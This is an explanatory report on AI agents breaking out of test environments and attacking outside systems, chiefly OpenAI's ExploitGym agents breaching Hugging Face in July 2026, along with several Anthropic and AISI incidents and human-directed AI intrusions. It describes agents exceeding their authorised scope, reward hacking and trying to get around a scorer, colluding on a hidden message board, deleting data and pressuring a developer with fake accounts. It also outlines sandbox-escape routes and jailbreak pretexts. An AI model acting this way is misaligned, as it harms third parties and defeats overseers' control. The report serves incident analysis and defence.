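# AI agents that attack third-party infrastructure, and how hosting platforms detect and contain them

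## What a model-hosting platform runs, and what happened in July 2026

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software and to look for weaknesses in computer systems. An agent's operator is the organisation or person that runs it and can stop it. Because agents work over ordinary network connections, they can end up acting on machines that belong to neither their user nor their operator. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models and datasets.

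### How an agent acts on other people's systems

A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program called a harness finds any tool instructions in that text, carries them out, and adds the results to what the model reads next. The model then writes another instruction, and the loop can run thousands of times. The test environment in the July case offered a shell, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages, though OpenAI notes in its technical report on the incident that the exact set varied with the task.

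The simplest way for an agent to reach an outside system is a web request. A GET request fetches a page, while other kinds of request send data, for example to upload a file. An agent that is only allowed to fetch pages can still send data by including it in the web address.

Many services also offer a programming interface (API), a set of addresses where programs send structured requests, such as to create a folder or return the first rows of a table. The service usually requires an access token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as an account or service, and the token doesn't show whether the holder is its owner.

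Shell commands are typed instructions to an operating system. An agent normally runs them on a machine its operator provides. If it gets somebody else's machine to run commands it chooses, security researchers call that code execution. With root access, the agent can run those commands with unlimited rights on the machine.

How far an agent can reach therefore depends on its tokens, its network routes and the model's skill. Operators who test agents put them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. They also limit egress, which is outbound traffic and the routes it can take. Complete isolation is awkward because a lot of programming work needs packages from the internet, so OpenAI used an internal package store that fetched them for the agents.

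### What the platform stores and runs

A hosting platform stores and serves other people's models, datasets, code or running programs. The basic unit on Hugging Face is the repository, a folder of files with a version history. Its owner can make it public, keep it private, or gate it so that people have to request access. Users upload files through the website or the API, and a token with write permission is enough to change a repository's contents.

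The platform also runs programs. Users write small applications called "Spaces", and Hugging Face hosts them. Hugging Face shows previews of datasets too, so a visitor can see the first rows in a browser without downloading the whole file. To produce a preview, a worker (a background program that processes uploaded files) has to open and interpret the file.

Hugging Face's workers run on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A cluster is a group of machines, a node is one machine in the cluster, and a pod is a unit of software running on a node. Each worker needs its own credentials, and in July 2026 the pods that processed datasets held secrets and tokens in their settings. OpenAI reports that its agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's systems beyond the clusters: its cloud accounts, private network, source code and internal messaging.

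Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intrusion began in the data-processing pipeline, where it considers AI platforms "uniquely exposed". "Uniquely" is a little strong, since any site that converts uploaded photographs or video also opens strangers' files, but dataset formats are unusually permissive. Some let a file point to other files or carry small templates that the reading program evaluates, and a platform that wants to be useful to researchers has reason to support these formats.

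The platform is also exposed because of what it stores. Private repositories hold other organisations' unreleased work, and the platform's own credentials can open them. Benchmark authors may keep test material on the platform with restricted access, and the agents broke in hoping to find some. Many companies also download models and packages from the platform and run them, so an intruder who altered those files could reach the companies' systems too. Hugging Face checked for this early on and found its published packages and container images (the ready-made bundles from which pods start) clean.

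### The July 2026 intrusion in outline

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The benchmark has 898 tasks, in each of which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work, and from 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents on the tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal research model, an unreleased and highly persistent OpenAI model. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

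The agents were not supposed to have uncontrolled access to the internet. They could install packages through Artifactory, a package store made by the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Agents had already gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June, and their traffic had caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took that installation offline, told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests the next day.

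On 8 July agents again got through Artifactory to the public internet, this time using a different zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker when it is first exploited. Late that evening one agent began leaving messages for others in the names of directories it created there. This grew into a message board where agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart swapped findings, tokens and tools. On 9 July they took over a web application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login, and used it as their base outside OpenAI. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

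On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face tokens on the open web. At about 04:40 UTC the next morning, it uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face worker to return files from the worker's machine, including production credentials. Around 16:00, another agent ran its own commands on a worker. Lateral movement (using access to one system to gain access to others) followed. According to OpenAI, getting from the first worker to administrator-level access across several clusters took under 13 hours.

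At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Activity had already fallen substantially when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network started an investigation, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI passed the credentials on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. OpenAI announced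 its involvement on 21 July.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, obtained root access on at least one node, gained administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or the closely related benchmark CyberGym. It found no changes to public models, datasets or Spaces. JFrog also had to fix flaws in Artifactory. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points to release notes that list eight, all credited to OpenAI. By 13 July, the agents had found no general way to fool the ExploitGym scorer.

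### Who could see what

Most of what outsiders know comes from four accounts, and the people behind each of them had different records to work from.

Hugging Face's engineers published their account on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). They had the platform's own logs and, by luck, some of the agents' logs, which they had retrieved from the Modal customer's machine while stopping the intrusion. They could therefore match the two sets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces their summary, which reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's animated replay of the same data, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), gives the exact total as 17,613.

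Most of the actions failed, Hugging Face told Fortune (2026), and not all of them took place on Hugging Face's machines. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the consultancy noze, lists 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had obtained a file from any worker, and 7,677 on 11 July alone. The campaign lasted four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to a passage of the reconstruction quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

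The engineers could not read the models' reasoning, so they had to infer that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the reasoning, think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, three weeks after a talk at the Black Hat security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) had already given a chronology based on that talk. OpenAI's staff had the agents' transcripts, the contents of Artifactory and the company's own security alerts. Their report covers the longest period of any account, from the first improvised messages between agents in May to the shutdown of the internal research model in late July. It also describes attacks on OpenAI's own network that Hugging Face could not have seen. OpenAI is also the party with the most to explain. It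 engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The report does not name one affected service, referring to it only as "Organization 1".

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August and published on the same day as OpenAI, without having seen its report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The agreed review period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include the extent of the damage, OpenAI's safeguards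 or its response.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The authors say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the units of text a model reads), far more than three people could read. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. The authors found several errors in the agents' work, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

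The fourth account, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, was published on 25 September and does not draw on either company's records. It began when three people at the startup Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found a set of shortened web links. Each link held a fragment of encoded text and the address of the next link, and the fragments joined up into scripts. The agents, which at first could only fetch pages, had created almost a million such links to get code onto the web. The three people and several collaborators decoded more than 80,000 payloads and released them with the credentials and infrastructure details removed.

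Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched its own findings and described them as duplicates of ones it already knew, but it had not known about this list of links. The links had stayed public for more than two months. The collection documents the scripts that agents tried to run, but only the companies' logs show whether a given script worked.

The headline counts also measure different things. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The 1,200 is more reliable because a plain text search of the transcripts returned 1,196. The 700 depends on judgements about what each agent was doing, and AI agents did much of that sorting. Hugging Face's figure of 17,613 counts actions, which can't be divided among individual agents.

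The accounts look inconsistent on a few points. For 10 July, OpenAI reports 14 exposed user credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised commits or branches. But OpenAI records that on 13 July an agent modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge changed code. The request was then closed and the branch deleted before any merge. Both statements can be true if the review looked at what was left afterwards, but neither company has said so.

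## Why agents act against systems outside their task

OpenAI's agents had no instruction to attack Hugging Face. Each agent had one ExploitGym task, with a program that had a known flaw and a secret string, the "flag", that it could obtain only by breaking into the program. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told agents to use the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail the task.

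### Tasks with no solution

In many ExploitGym tasks, the specified bug doesn't lead to the flag. Real bugs can be useless to an attacker, and it is often hard to tell in advance which ones are. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) for which no model has produced a correct answer in any of OpenAI's attempts. The two figures may differ because OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct flag, so a model could pass an "impossible" task by another route.

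Those 198 tasks make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks, and some model had solved only about 15 of them. On that count, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Working time probably explains part of that gap, since an agent that solves its task early stops and doesn't explore. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. Participation also varied with reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before acting, and some agents were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers can get. These figures don't separate the effect of a hopeless task from the effect of the extra time agents spend on it.

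The agent that started the main board was stuck because the program discarded the flaw's output without using it, so nothing an attacker put there could have any effect. The agent had worked this out, and its first message asked other agents for an idea.

Blocked tasks had the same effect outside hacking exercises. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files in Google Drive, but it had no internet access and could not open them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to trick Artifactory, the internal package store, into fetching material from outside, but failed.

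Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic acknowledges that before these incidents it had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

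### What training had rewarded

A blocked task explains why an agent looks for another route, but not why it is willing to go through somebody else's servers. OpenAI looked for an explanation in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the model finds an unintended way to score well, which researchers call reward hacking, training strengthens that too.

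OpenAI gives two examples from the training of the models involved. In the first, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a weakness that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, then obtained the program and copied the answer. It received a reward for doing so. In the second, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had root privileges, and used them to change the time from outside the site.

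To see how common this was, OpenAI reviewed the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure also rose in one of those runs. In that same run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. The July agents had also trained when an improvised message board and a route to the internet through Artifactory already existed, so their methods that month were not entirely new to the model.

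Most of the cheating was mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI says that users often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise during training.

This is a plausible history, though it rests on trends within OpenAI's own runs. OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model trained without the faulty rewards, and the training history lay outside the remit of Wijk and colleagues. Anthropic's findings are also less tidy. It searched for the origin of the slanted reasoning in its own incidents and found examples in its reinforcement learning transcripts, but their rate did not increase over training, and it could not identify a single root cause. (The two companies did measure different things: OpenAI mostly counted actions, while Anthropic counted a way of reasoning.)

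The internal research model's training for persistence can't be the whole explanation either, because 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues' dataset linked to the main board came from the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't tell which model was more prone to joining without knowing how many agents were launched on each.

### What the agents hoped to find

A desire for the answer key does not easily explain the agents' actions, because they could already produce the answers. Hugging Face's engineers inferred this motive, and OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, and one agent confirmed the method by extracting a real flag and comparing it with a calculated one. From then on, an agent could calculate the flag for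 its task and submit it.

The agents held back from submitting calculated flags because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read each transcript and reject any flag not captured through the specified flaw. They described agents that had seen their flag too early as "poisoned". The agents broke into another company partly to get around this check, but OpenAI's setup did not have one and would have accepted a calculated flag.

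The agents first became interested in Hugging Face because of a restricted dataset there, which held records of another language model, GLM-5, attempting CyberGym tasks. The agent that had started the board thought the records might be useful and asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to tag the motives in 100 transcripts, all from agents that joined the attack in the peak hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

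| Motive expressed by the agent | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The tagging agent, asked to pick one main motive, chose the scorer in around 60% of cases and solutions or records in roughly 30%. There was no time to check the tags closely, and the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want a record of another attempt to see how the scorer had treated it. The answer-key account therefore explains only part of the behavior.

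Many agents had no clear plan. The agent that first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face worker had reasoned that even the logs of failed attempts might contain something new. One of the main coordinators on the board hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be serving the ExploitGym target programs, and seems to have lost interest when other agents found no sign of it. Agents like these would probably still have been interested in the platform if the answer files had been locked away.

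### Knowing it was out of scope

The agents did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the exercise. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for any agent concluding that the attack was an intended part of the task, and found none.

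Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Agents assigned work to one another. Some acted as recruiters and pressed agents that were low on budget to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but produce information for the rest. One agent decided that it should "obey collective". OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the habit carried over to improvised channels. An agent with that training may well treat a message from another agent as an instruction.

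But an agent doesn't need a group to attack a third party. In each run in Anthropic's four incidents, a Claude model worked alone. In the July intrusion, by contrast, the board spread the attack to agents that might never have thought of it.

Some agents raised ethical objections, but these rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another chose not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third found a way to send email from a compromised system and asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner to request access. An agent with the handle 38148c vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The agent that found the Hugging Face tokens and uploaded the first malicious dataset used the same handle.

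Almost no agent considered telling a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it, and none of those agents told a person. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to report, though they did not look for one. A few raised the problem on the message board instead.

### What a production prompt changes

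The July agents ran with light, generic system prompts (the standing instructions an operator puts before a task). OpenAI's products use more elaborate prompts that encourage a model to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold with the production harness and system prompt.

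The result suggests that a simple change to the prompt can suppress most of the behaviour, and that the behaviour is not a fixed property of a model. It also makes running tests without such prompts harder to justify. Operators may have good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking when measuring hacking ability, but they can tell a model to leave third parties alone without stopping it from attacking its assigned target.

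It is less clear how widely this result applies. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives a ratio without the underlying rates. One passage of its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness and another to the harness of Codex, its coding product. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the test doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the tested agents ran for days with hundreds of other agents urging them on, as the July agents did.

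Scale also matters. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, so a 100-fold reduction applied evenly would have left seven. Seven agents could not have organised the same campaign, but a single agent found the tokens and built the first dataset that extracted production credentials.

### Instructions with gaps

Some agents cause trouble even when nothing obstructs their task. On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models in evaluations and internal use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case, which involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing and had a police form for tips. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who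 matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The tip, dated 18 July, never got past the police department's spam folder. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

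Nothing had blocked Haiku, and no scorer or group of peers was involved. Its list of prohibitions did not include the harmful act. Such a list can never be complete when the pages are random, but a rule against sending anything to a live site would have covered this case.

Other actions in the October report look more like those of the July agents. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that a site offered only for a fee. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the behaviour occurred in internal use as well as in tests. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that some of the websites belonged to government bodies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.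 The goals were ordinary, and the obstacle was a paywall or a refused request, whereas at OpenAI it had been an impossible exercise.

Unclear scope also contributed to one of Anthropic's four earlier incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, the same format ExploitGym uses, against a fictional company. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The prompt also did not specify which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because the exercise network could reach it. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

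Anthropic tested this explanation by editing the evidence the model saw and restarting it from points in the original transcript. When the edits added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. The misunderstanding about permission therefore seems to have been a cause of this model's behaviour, but OpenAI's agents did not share it.

### Treating a real target as simulated

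In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security vendor's database. Throughout the incident, the model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

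At the end of July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since withdrawn this view, saying that the model's own statements were not enough to support such firm claims about its beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Resampling also cast doubt on the earlier view. Edits that made the environment look less like a simulation led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but they did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence of a real system was unambiguous.

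Anthropic now names two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when that could do harm. An internal Anthropic research model showed a milder version. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its error and stopped, but that may have been luck, because the model carried on in most reruns.

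The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar case in July during a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across several models, 10 of which involved unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If both reports count in the same way, the other models acted this way in only one of their 79 runs.

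AISI had given the agents open internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in such a setup attacked real targets. The setup made the attacks possible, but agents attacked no real targets in 112 of the 122 runs, and the difference between models suggests that the model matters too.

AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It reports no real-world harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model had reasoned that GitHub, which hosts the project, was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the test. Mythos 5 agents also improvised cooperation, as OpenAI's models have. In another run, one agent published its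 own GitHub credentials so that other agents in the test could use them, and later left instructions for coordinating.

AISI then rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and replayed it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) compares what the model did in the scenario with its answers to direct questions about the scenario. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

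These replays have a weakness, because a model that calls one simulated is right. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat the behaviour as important evidence, because the model's stated grounds were poor and it had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real.

Newer Claude models behave better in simulated replays, but a replay can't easily distinguish a model that has become more careful from one that has become better at recognising replays. In Anthropic's replication of the PyPI scenario, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer Claude models also attacked less in AISI's replays, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's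 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Suspecting a test could make a model attack less because it is being evaluated, or more because it assumes nobody can get hurt.

### Which causes respond to which controls

None of these causes is present in every case. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks but knew their target was real and off limits. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real and thought it was allowed to act against it. Mythos 5 called its targets simulated and gave little weight to evidence that they were real, while Haiku came across a form that nobody had told it to leave alone. But all of the agents could reach outside systems, and all but the few that refused or stopped carried on with the task when they had reason to pause.

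Different causes need different remedies. Clearer authorisation helped with Opus 4.7, and a fuller prompt helped with OpenAI's models. More evidence that the target was real had little effect on Mythos 5 until that evidence was overwhelming. Written rules did not stop the agents in July, even though the agents understood them. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

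Operators can remove some of the pressure before a run starts. They can check whether tasks are solvable, name the systems that are in scope, and let an agent end a run by reporting that the task is impossible. They can also give agents a way to contact a person, which the July agents thought they lacked. Some agents will carry on anyway, so Anthropic has added a control that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic has also cut live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

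A hosting platform cannot control a visiting agent's prompt or training. It can state on restricted pages that access requires the owner's permission and give an address for reporting exposed credentials, which might stop an agent that is unsure whether it is allowed in. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already knew they were not allowed in, so the platform has to protect benchmark records and credentials as it would against a deliberate intruder.

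## Intrusions that people direct, and how capable agents are

Spies and criminals also use agents to attack other people's systems. To the targeted platform, these agents' requests can look the same as those of a test agent that has strayed outside its test, but a person has chosen the target and usually steps in during the attack. How often the person has to step in is a rough measure of how capable the agent is.

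### Espionage with human approval

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

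The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude that could not see the wider plan. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an attack that used it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. People also decided when Claude could use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take.

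Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. But people made nearly all the important decisions. In the July 2026 intrusion, the agents also made the important decisions.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so people had to check its results. In November 2025 Anthropic called such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents started from an uploaded dataset and gained control of several clusters without anyone checking their work.

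The Express Tribune points out that Anthropic published a detailed narrative but did not name the victims or release the technical data others would need to confirm it. The 80 to 90% figure therefore depends on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic could also see only what the group did through Claude, so its records leave out any work done by other means.

### One operator and nine government bodies

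Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, which investigated the breaches, concluded that one person was responsible, although Live Science describes a small group. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers.

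According to the wiki entry *Gambit Security* (ai-era.pages.dev), Gambit counted 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-run commands over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so this attacker directed the AI much more closely than the GTG-1002 operators, who could leave Claude alone for hours. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) also describes a mix of manual work and automation, which greatly shortened the time from first entry to full control of a system. The attacker got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the requests as part of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws.

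The attacker took over hundreds of internal systems and copied about 150 gigabytes of data, reportedly including 195 million citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

### Ransomware without a way to pay

In mid-2026, the security company Sysdig documented an extortion attack by an operator it named JADEPUFFER. Sysdig considers the attack the first known case of ransomware in which a language model ran the whole operation. The agent used a publicly catalogued flaw to enter an internet-facing server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. From there it reached a production database and ran a destructive extortion routine. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* adds that the agent worked on several tasks at once, used a second known flaw, dating from 2021, and switched methods when one failed.

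Aaron Walton of the security company Expel is more sceptical, according to *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026). He says that a person, apparently an unskilled one, still directed the model. The victim had no way to pay because the attack gave no bitcoin address, and the attacker could not have restored the data anyway because the attack stored no decryption keys.

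Sysdig and Walton can both be right if a person chose the goal and the model carried it out. The blunders make JADEPUFFER look less impressive as a criminal business, but they offer defenders little reassurance, because the operator still reached a production database and damaged it despite failing to ask for money properly.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* that the agents got in through third-party business software. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that they reached sales, human resources and IT systems.

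Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, Slack messages, and details of pay and job offers among the data reached. Anthropic says the agents did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also says its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

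The companies also disagree about whether Cathedral should have done this. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) records that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards for security research. The startup's agents found a way in through a supplier's software within half a day, even though Anthropic studies AI-driven attacks. Anthropic says the data it most needed to protect stayed out of reach.

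### What the cyber ranges measured

Real intrusions are a poor guide to ability because most failures go unreported. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No defenders opposed the model, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range.

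| Range | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
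| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The middle rows come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines watches for malicious activity. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started with a machine connected to the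 network but no network account. The only guidance it received was to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's built-in administrator.

The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

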